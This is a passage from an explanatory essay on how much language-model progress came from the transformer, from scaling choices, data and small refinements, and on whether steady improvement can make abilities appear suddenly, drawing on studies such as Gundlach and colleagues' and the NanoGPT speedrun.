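The leading translation programs before 2017 were mostly recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. After each word, the network updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory of the sentence so far. Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sentences because the influence of the early words fades. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, reduces this problem with gates that learn what to keep in memory, what to erase and what to pass on.

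Early neural translation systems combined two recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the original sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder produced the translation from that list. A fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed this bottleneck with a mechanism called attention. The new encoder kept a separate list of numbers for every word. Before producing each word of the translation, the decoder scored the relevance of every original word, turned the scores into weights, and used the weighted average of the lists.

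They trained networks with and without attention for about five days each on the same English and French texts. Attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. BLEU measures how closely a program's wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) found a gain of 5 points from English to German. Both gains are larger than any the transformer brought in 2017, but they started from a low level. An older type of program that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3 on the same English–French test.

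### How the transformer works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and kept attention. In their design, each word in a text gathers information from the other words through self-attention. The network turns each word into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of all the words, and the better a key matches, the more that word's value contributes to the result. For a whole text at once, the calculation is

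Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ contains a matching score for every pair of words. The softmax function turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives the weighted average of the values. A transformer does several of these calculations in parallel in each of many layers. Because the calculation ignores word order, the network also receives a signal for each word's position.

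A recurrent network cannot process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth. During training, a transformer processes all the words at the same time, which makes much better use of a GPU. It can also pass information directly between distant words, but the number of pairs of words it compares grows with the square of the text's length.

Before the transformer, researchers had used self-attention for reading comprehension and summarisation. Two earlier translation models, ByteNet and ConvS2S, had replaced recurrence with convolution to process words in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues believed the transformer was the first such model to rely entirely on self-attention.

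### The gain in 2017

The table compares the transformer with the best earlier systems. An ensemble averages the predictions of several trained models. A mixture of experts is a network that uses only some of its parts for each word.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM with mixture of experts | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
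| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The winner of a 2014 translation contest scored 20.7 on the English–German test. The best score then rose by about 1.9 points a year until the transformer appeared, so the large transformer's lead of 2 points equals roughly one year of progress. Its lead on the English–French test was only half a point.

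The savings in compute were more impressive. The small transformer beat the best earlier single model at translating into German with a sixth of the compute, and the large one did so for French with a fifth. Because the transformers beat the earlier scores rather than just matching them, the compute-equivalent gain was at least sixfold for German and fivefold for French.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimate a gain of 20 to 50 from the same results, but they compare the transformer with the ensembles. Each ensemble used eight times as much compute as its single model and scored only about one point higher, so most of the difference between 5 and 50 comes from the ensembles' inefficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues instead estimate a gain of 7.2 from their historical record of language models, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They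 equate this gain with nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

Even these figures may overstate how much the design itself improved translation. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) added techniques from the transformer, such as running several attention calculations side by side, to an LSTM translator that already had attention. The group included several of the transformer's designers. Their improved LSTM scored 28.5 in German, compared with 27.9 for a large transformer trained in the same framework, and 41.0 in French, compared with 40.7. It needed about 1.7 times as much GPU time as the transformer for German and about twice as much for French. Much of the transformer's lead thus came from techniques that an LSTM could also use.

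Translation researchers switched to the transformer. According to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), virtually every system in the main 2018 contest for translating news used it.

### Why the advantage grows with compute

Translation programs usually handle one sentence at a time, which does little to expose the LSTM's weakness on long passages. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word in much longer text. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers near the start of a passage but fell behind later in it.

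Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gap changes with compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million adjustable numbers and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. For each design, they first tested eight learning rates (which set how much the network changes at each training step) at each of eleven sizes. They then kept the runs that had reached the lowest loss for their compute, subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a curve to each design:

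Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Increasing compute tenfold cuts the transformer's reducible loss by about 19% but the LSTM's by only 14%. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. Lowering that loss to 2.5 takes about 27 times as much compute for the transformer and 98 times as much for the LSTM. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows by a factor of 3.6 (98/27), to about 29 times at a reducible loss of 2.5.

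The gain grows with compute because the exponents differ. If they were equal, both designs would need the same multiple of compute for each further improvement, and the gain would stay at 7.9. On the fitted curves, the gain rises about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Extending the curves to the amount of compute typical of 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

That is far more than the estimate of 7.2 by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, partly because they assumed that the transformer lowers reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, which limited how much the gain could grow. They estimated that percentage at 4.6%. Gundlach and colleagues also compare their result with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. That figure comes from Hernandez and Brown, who found that the transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute.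 Their figure also includes three years of other improvements.

### The balance between model size and data

The advice on how to use a compute budget also changed, and the change mattered more at larger scales. A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text.

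*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reached a different answer after experiments with more than 400 models. It found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. Chinchilla used the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and learned from four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on a large range of tests.

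Later studies attributed the earlier advice mainly to technical choices in small experiments, such as leaving part of each model out of its measured size. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from correcting the mistake grew with training compute, from about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP to 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴. They assume that developers switched from the earlier rule to the later one, although nobody knows what recipe many of the models used. Part of this progress may also be the repair of a recent error, since only developers who had followed the 2020 advice gained from the correction.

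### How much later progress came from the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate the total gain over LSTMs at a compute scale of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer, sized by the 2020 advice | 352 | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
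| All the smaller changes they include | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,400 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each one's share of the total has to be calculated in logarithms. The transformer's 352-fold gain is about 8.5 of the 11.7 total doublings, or 72%. The total gain is a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolated for roughly the same period. Better training data and other omitted improvements might account for some of the difference.

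Small models gained much less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from all these changes could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in hardware over ten years.

### One insight that looks like steady invention

The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. So if researchers had discovered nothing after 2017 and developers had only trained larger transformers each year, anyone comparing those models with LSTMs would still have found that algorithms were improving every year.

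Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers. If their compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, their gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. Their gain over dense transformers, which use the whole network for every word, is assumed to stay at twofold, so the rate of progress measured against those is zero. Both comparisons use the same models and differ only in the reference algorithm.

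The zero depends on the assumption that a mixture of experts gives the same gain over a dense transformer at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay on how these results affect forecasts, cites two studies that each suggest the gain grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The measured rate against dense transformers would then be above zero, but a single idea would again account for several years of apparent progress.

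Steady yearly progress can therefore come from steady spending on compute by developers who already have the important idea. The measured rate of progress is then a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing, because most of the gain might stop too.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

These conclusions are extrapolated from very small models. The largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (estimating training compute as roughly 6 × N × D), some 65,000 times less than the 2023 figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated even further. If an early transformer with well-balanced size and data has a gain of about 1,300 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, around eight orders of magnitude more than Gundlach and colleagues used to train their LSTMs. Nobody has trained an LSTM of this kind at that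 scale, and it might perform better or worse than the extrapolation suggests.

The result is also very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents, which is only 0.026. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered that difference by a quarter, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the gain at 6,930, twice the current figure. The transformer and the correction to the balance of model size and data still supplied most of the gain throughout the range they tested, so the finding that progress was concentrated in these two changes is more robust than the estimate of the total gain.

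The LSTM may have been a weak baseline. It had one layer at every size, while the transformers grew to as many as 16. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse throughout and improved more slowly with compute. But the successful LSTM translators had eight or more layers and used techniques that made deep networks easier to train. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The LSTM in these experiments also lacked attention, so some of the transformer's gain over it comes from attention, which was introduced in 2014. The texts were only 128 words or word fragments long, which may bias the comparison against the transformer, because its advantage is larger in long passages.

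Researchers disagree about whether a new design can change the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2022 in which changes of design or training method barely altered it, and theoretical work that traces it mainly to the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also found evidence that the data matters. When they trained transformers on text generated by progressively simpler language models, the exponents shifted steadily. But the data cannot explain the difference between transformers and LSTMs trained on the same text. Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced several essential scaling results with two-layer transformers, which offers some reassurance that small experiments can be informative.

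Other evidence suggests that the design does matter. A 2021 study of speech models found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) compared many designs and found that some did reasonably well when small but poorly when enlarged.

Sanderson and colleagues also say that the transformer's benefits depend on compute, but they did not train an LSTM to test this. They tested smaller changes, in models with about 50 million and 110 million adjustable numbers. Sparse attention, which compares only some pairs of words, had a gain of 0.52 in the smaller model, so it roughly doubled the compute needed, and 0.96 in the larger one. They take this as a sign that such methods help only at scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a gain of 0.96 is still a slight loss. The gains from two changes that they classify as independent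 of compute fell from about 1.9 in the smaller model to 1.4 in the larger one.

Recurrence itself may not have been what held LSTMs back. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a modern recurrent network that can process words in parallel during training. Across 672 training runs, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than a standard transformer for the same compute. The group has a stake in the outcome, since it includes one of the LSTM's inventors and several employees of a company working on the xLSTM. Still, its experiments used far more compute than those of Gundlach and colleagues. If the result is right, there was another way to overcome the old LSTM's limits, though the xLSTM came much later and borrowed heavily from the transformer's layout.

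### A growing lead

In the terms used for AlexNet and AlphaGo, the transformer looks more like a slope change than a level jump. In 2017 it put translation scores about a year ahead. On the fitted curves for predicting text, its 77-fold gain equalled about three years of growth in compute at 4.1-fold a year. By 2023 the gain of an early transformer with well-balanced size and data had reached about 1,300-fold, or five years of growth. The exact figures are doubtful for the reasons above, but a lead that widens with compute would help explain why the historical record of language models seems to show faster progress after the start of 2017.

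Counting operations may understate the transformer's importance. The transformer processes words in parallel, so developers could train much larger models in a reasonable time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that some of the later progress they credit to compute may therefore have depended on the transformer too.

The jump would have been larger if the transformer had been discovered later. In 2017 few developers could train models large enough to show its full advantage, so the gain arrived gradually. Had researchers discovered it in 2023, with LSTMs still in use and the same amount of compute available, a gain of a factor of hundreds or even a thousand might have arrived at once. Forethought argues that such a delay is unlikely because growing compute makes this kind of innovation easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today. That reasoning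 applies only to people with enough compute to run the test. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some innovations may reduce performance in small models but improve it in large ones, so a group limited to small experiments would discard them.

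## Does the rest of the progress come from many small improvements or from data?

Smaller design changes account for only 12% of Gundlach and colleagues' total efficiency gain, measured in logarithms, and the rest comes from the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training text. But that total excludes better training data and stops in 2023. The rest of the progress could come from small refinements, better data or larger advances that companies keep private, and the evidence on these three is very uneven.

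### What single design changes are worth

Gundlach and colleagues measured the smaller changes with ablations. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent.

| Change | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after | Keeps signals within a workable range | 1.87 |
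| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how far to adjust each number during training | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position signals | Tells the network the order of the words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | Sets how the artificial neurons respond | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Shrink the adjustments as training goes on | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubles efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, the largest change equals about seven months of progress and the smallest about two weeks. Some of the figures also depend on the training setup. Other studies put the gain from rotary position encodings between 1.1 and 1.7 times, and one found that plain gradient descent performs nearly as well as AdamW when researchers tune it well.

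Together, the changes improve efficiency less than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying the gains predicts that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM in these small experiments, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four of the older components at once. By the same calculation, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They suggest the analogy of a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Swapping in one old part would therefore exaggerate how much that part has improved.

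The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs, while individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9. But the combined gain is below the product with both methods, so a list of published improvements is a poor guide to total progress.

The benefit of these refinements also grows little with scale. On the fitted curves, a millionfold increase in compute would raise the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one by a factor of about 1.8. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a larger factor than that with every tenfold increase.

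### Better training data

Gundlach and colleagues left datasets out because their only figure, a gain of at most threefold, came from other studies and seemed too uncertain.

An experiment from September 2026 directly compared the effects of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it used one openly published model recipe (the network's design, training rule and settings) and one public collection of text. The earliest recipe was that of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and the earliest collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest collection drew on a much larger part of the web, with a trained classifier selecting the pages most likely to improve a model. The researchers trained small models with combinations of recipes and collections. Losses measured on different collections are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice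 questions.

With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe gave 3.7. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the sum of these gains. The gains do not seem to multiply fully here either. Their product is 44, but changing both together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, only a little more than changing the text alone.

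The experiment probably understates how much the recipes contributed to the largest models. Its biggest training runs used about one ten-millionth of the compute of the largest commercial ones. Much design research has aimed to make large runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting bigger models and longer texts into memory. These problems rarely arise in small models, so the solutions improve them little.

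Careful data selection may also help large models less than small ones, because small models have less capacity and strict filtering leaves less text, which a large model would have to be trained on many times. The measured value of a dataset also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on one collection from the middle of the period, rich in computer code, scientific papers and legal opinions, scored much worse than those trained on the 2019 web pages, probably because the ten benchmarks consisted largely of questions in ordinary English.

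Some researchers argue that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They point out that Qwen3, released by Alibaba in 2025, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. They attribute most of the difference to training material written to teach the skills that benchmarks measure, and note that AI companies spend billions of dollars on questions and worked answers from experts. The comparison isn't controlled, since Qwen3 was also trained on much more text. But the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, agrees that a lot of the improvement came from data, including expert-written material and text generated by stronger models.

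Hans Gundlach is more sceptical of the data argument. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) looks at attempts to reproduce GPT-2 with modern text. The smallest version matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible ending for a passage, after processing about a tenth as much text. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, and had not balanced model size against data well. He suspects that better text alone, at a fixed quantity, gave a two- to fourfold gain over the period, and that better use of text raises this to tenfold or more.

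Data and method are hard to separate. AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on games it played against itself, so its algorithm produced its training data. The same is true, to a lesser degree, when a company uses one language model to write training text for another.

Data could in principle produce a jump. If one company obtained a 12-fold gain from data all at once, that would equal more than two years of progress at threefold a year. The publicly known datasets instead came out over six years, and at least one did worse than an earlier one on the benchmarks used.

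### A contest with a dated record of every step

The clearest public record of small improvements comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an online contest that began in 2024. Contestants compete to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the shortest time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules, which forbid changes to the training text, so faster times come from improvements in design, training and engineering rather than better data. The table lists some of the first nineteen records, including all the largest steps.

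| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change | Speed-up over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45 | Starting point | – |
| 2 | 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Learning rate and rotary position signals | 1.43 |
| 3 | 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | The Muon optimizer | 1.26 |
| 5 | 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Four changes to the network | 1.47 |
| 9 | 6 November 2024 | 8.2 | Extra connections between layers, and other changes | 1.32 |
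| 12 | 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, with much longer passages of text | 1.43 |
| 19 | 13 January 2025 | 3.14 | Less precise arithmetic in one layer, and other changes | 1.08 |

Each record was less than 1.5 times as fast as the one before it. But someone who checked only on 1 October 2024 and 1 January 2025 would have seen the time fall from 31.4 minutes to 3.57, a ninefold improvement, with fifteen records in between. AI companies also release models only every few months, so many private refinements can look like one large advance from outside.

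METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which 36 contributors had set by March 2026. By then the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. A METR analyst judged, with help from an AI system, how original each idea was and where it came from. Relatively simple ideas, such as adjusting settings, using a new software library or adapting a known technique, accounted for a speed-up of about 21-fold, which is nearly nine tenths of the total on a logarithmic scale. Record 12, for example, came mostly from switching to a newly released library.

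METR labelled only one idea a breakthrough, the Muon optimizer. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its adjustable numbers, and Muon evens out each change so that a few strong directions do not dominate it. Developers later used it to train large Chinese models, including Kimi K2. According to Jordan, models learned as much with Muon as with Adam, the standard optimizer, from about a third less text. But several ordinary records cut the contest time by more than Muon did. Muon also had close precedents, since Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested its central calculation, and the contest's organisers had worked out many of the details on image classifiers.

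Much of the early speed-up came from catching up with published research. By METR's count, techniques copied from elsewhere gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ones 3.0-fold and newly invented ones 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records introduced new ideas. The starting point resembled GPT-2, so the contestants were applying years of published research within a few months. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets about 1.6-fold a year, with nearly all of the contest's speed-up coming from fewer operations rather than faster execution.

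Once the contestants had caught up, progress became slower and more regular. METR (2026) later analyzed 82 records and found that the record time fell another 57% after record 19, with no single contribution of more than 8%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes part of this period, and one of the changes it lists saved about three seconds.

METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. One contributor experimented for about 20 hours before finding a promising signal for a single record, whereas another record took ten minutes. The average effort needed for a 1% improvement barely changed while the training time halved, although the effort estimate is very rough.

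Steady small gains in a contest do not prove that progress at the largest scale is equally steady. Jordan accepts that some of the techniques are unlikely to work in much larger models. In one test, the contest's October 2024 design, enlarged to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag at 2.5 times lower cost than an earlier reproduction, while the small version was about 3.5 times as fast as the contest's starting point. The contest also favours ideas that help quickly at one size, so it could miss an innovation that helps only with more compute.

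The contest's gain of around 30-fold is hard to reconcile with the 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes in the data experiment. The contestants tuned everything for one small model and one target loss, which a general-purpose recipe cannot do. The two projects also used different tests and baselines. Their results are more consistent on how gains arrive than on the size of the total gain.

### Why GPT-2 became so cheap to reproduce

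Byrnes tried to break a much larger saving into its parts. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In early 2026, nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests multiplying a factor of 6 from hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering for particular chips.

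Byrnes chose these rough guesses to be consistent with the total and did not test them. Gundlach estimates that the price of a computation fell about 10-fold between 2019 and 2024. Using that figure for hardware would leave 60-fold for everything else, compared with 100-fold in Byrnes's account. Gundlach's estimate for engineering, from a 2024 reproduction of GPT-2, is 2.25-fold, close to Byrnes's. But he warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so engineering might have contributed almost nothing or considerably more than 2.25-fold.

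Even an exact breakdown would not show whether progress was smooth, because it compares only the first and last years. But one sudden discovery is unlikely to explain the whole fall in cost, because data, chips and learning algorithms each contributed, and many people worked on all three.

### What companies may be keeping private

People inside the leading companies describe a mixture of small and large gains. Amodei (2025), in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writes that every frontier company regularly discovers "compute multipliers". Small ones (about 1.2-fold) are frequent, medium ones (about 2-fold) appear sometimes, and very large ones (about 10-fold) appear "every once in a while". At Amodei's estimated rate of fourfold a year, which also covers hardware efficiency, a small gain equals about seven weeks of progress and a medium one six months. Eight small gains would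 be enough for a year's progress, but a single very large one would be a substantial jump, equal to about twenty months.

Byrnes doubts that fourfold yearly gains in efficiency can all be separate from growth in compute. They would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. Even on a more generous reading, he thinks Amodei's description implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold, of which just three tenfold discoveries would supply a factor of 1,000. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer, have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018.

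His explanation is double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, then buys more chips, and communication between them lowers this to 40%. If its engineers restore the figure to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but an outsider sees only more compute at the old efficiency. Multiplying that 1.5 by the growth in compute would count the same gain twice. The second example is a new chip that can work with less precise numbers. If adapting the software to it cuts costs by a factor of 1.3, the company may credit its software, although the price and speed of the hardware already reflect that saving.

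Published figures fit the first example. A commenter on the essay compiled data on five large training systems from 2019 to 2025. They used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity, with no steady rise over time. Engineers have evidently worked hard to keep efficiency from falling as clusters grew.

The charge is weaker against Amodei's fourfold estimate, which another commenter pointed out was a guess about the current rate. Amodei wrote that progress had probably sped up since 2020, when his team estimated 1.68-fold a year. Byrnes also acknowledges that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei knows the subject unusually well. Double counting would inflate the total gain, but an occasional tenfold discovery would still be possible.

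The public experiments cover too few of the methods now in use to settle this. The commenter who collected the capacity figures listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that Muon alone gives about a twofold gain. Gundlach replied that they had deliberately ended the study's coverage in early 2023, and that he considered several of the later techniques important.

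DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher shows how far private practice can be ahead of public knowledge. According to the same commenter, two families of openly documented models from 2023 needed about ten times as much compute as Gopher to match its performance on HellaSwag. The commenter saw this as a sign of better algorithms, although Gopher's published description contained no obvious explanation. Byrnes replied that DeepMind's training data included about twenty times as much text from books. Outsiders could not tell whether the tenfold advantage came from data or method, or whether DeepMind had gained it in one step.

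More recent public records show no clear change in pace either, according to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which examined seven long-running measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the speedrun. The gains that companies announce can be small. For example, Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AI system AlphaEvolve had sped up one important calculation in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. But METR warns that companies may be finding efficiency gains faster than the public measures show, without disclosing them. They would have the most reason to keep a method secret if it improved efficiency tenfold.

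## Can steady improvement make an ability appear suddenly?

A new ability can appear suddenly even while methods and compute improve steadily. People outside an AI company notice whether a model can do a task, not the compute-equivalent gain of the method behind it. Researchers have argued about how often abilities appear this way since 2022, when language models seemed to acquire skills all at once. The question came up again in 2026, when AI systems solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months.

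### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of short sums and multiplications, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

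Scale could also produce an ability that people had thought would require a new idea. GPT-3 failed a test of understanding words in context, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance on the same test without the changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

These jumps appear when models are plotted against compute rather than time, and the models are far apart in compute. The largest GPT-3 model used about 13 times as much compute as the next largest. At the current growth rate of fivefold a year, compute takes more than a year and a half to increase that much.

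### The effect of all-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring created most of these jumps. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the answer earns credit only if every step is right. If errors are independent, the chance of success is

p^L

For a 30-step task, raising the accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from 4% to 74%. The table shows the effect of halving the error rate per step every year.

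| Year | Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 30 steps | Success on 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 21% | 0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 78% | 47% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 88% | 69% | 2% |

The rate of improvement never changes, yet the 300-step task looks hopeless for four years, and three more halvings of the error rate would raise the success rate to 63%. Each halving also roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete half the time, so steady halving would make METR's time horizon grow exponentially. The formula is only approximate, since errors are not independent and a model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake.

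Schaeffer and his co-authors used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether the choice of scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden. When they counted how many parts of each answer were wrong, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

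The published figures for three-digit addition fit this account. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, reports accuracy of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would be 22%, 43% and 93%, a fairly even climb of 13 to 19 points for each doubling in size. But the error rate per digit would still have fallen eightfold between the last two models, far faster than overall loss falls with compute, so harsh scoring explains why the curve looks like a step but not why the model got better at addition so quickly.

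### Abilities that stay abrupt

Some abilities still appeared suddenly when researchers gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already reported this for four tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. Berti and colleagues also question whether counting the wrong parts of an answer is a sensible way to grade arithmetic. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

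Du and colleagues followed three models through training. Scores on MMLU stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then climbed, even when the scoring took account of how much probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss was falling gradually, so scores can turn sharply upward during ordinary training, without a new method.

More recent work points to chance, rather than scoring, as an explanation for sudden jumps. Researchers normally train one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random starting points per size. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not. The share of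 successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could have seen a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck.

The two clusters remained when error was measured on a continuous scale, so the scoring method did not create them. There was also a true threshold size below which no model learned the longer sums, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded. A test on a real language model gave similar results. The researchers reset the last part of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and retrained it 80 times on data that was 10% exam questions. The retrained copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups, one of which never learned to answer in the required format. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned it every time.

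*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside the network. The researchers studied copies of small language models saved at many points in training, with ten random starts at each of five sizes. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated list of numbers. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same point, parts of the attention mechanism learned to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. When the researchers transplanted the attention patterns of 16 of these parts into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability. Larger models made the jump earlier and more reliably.

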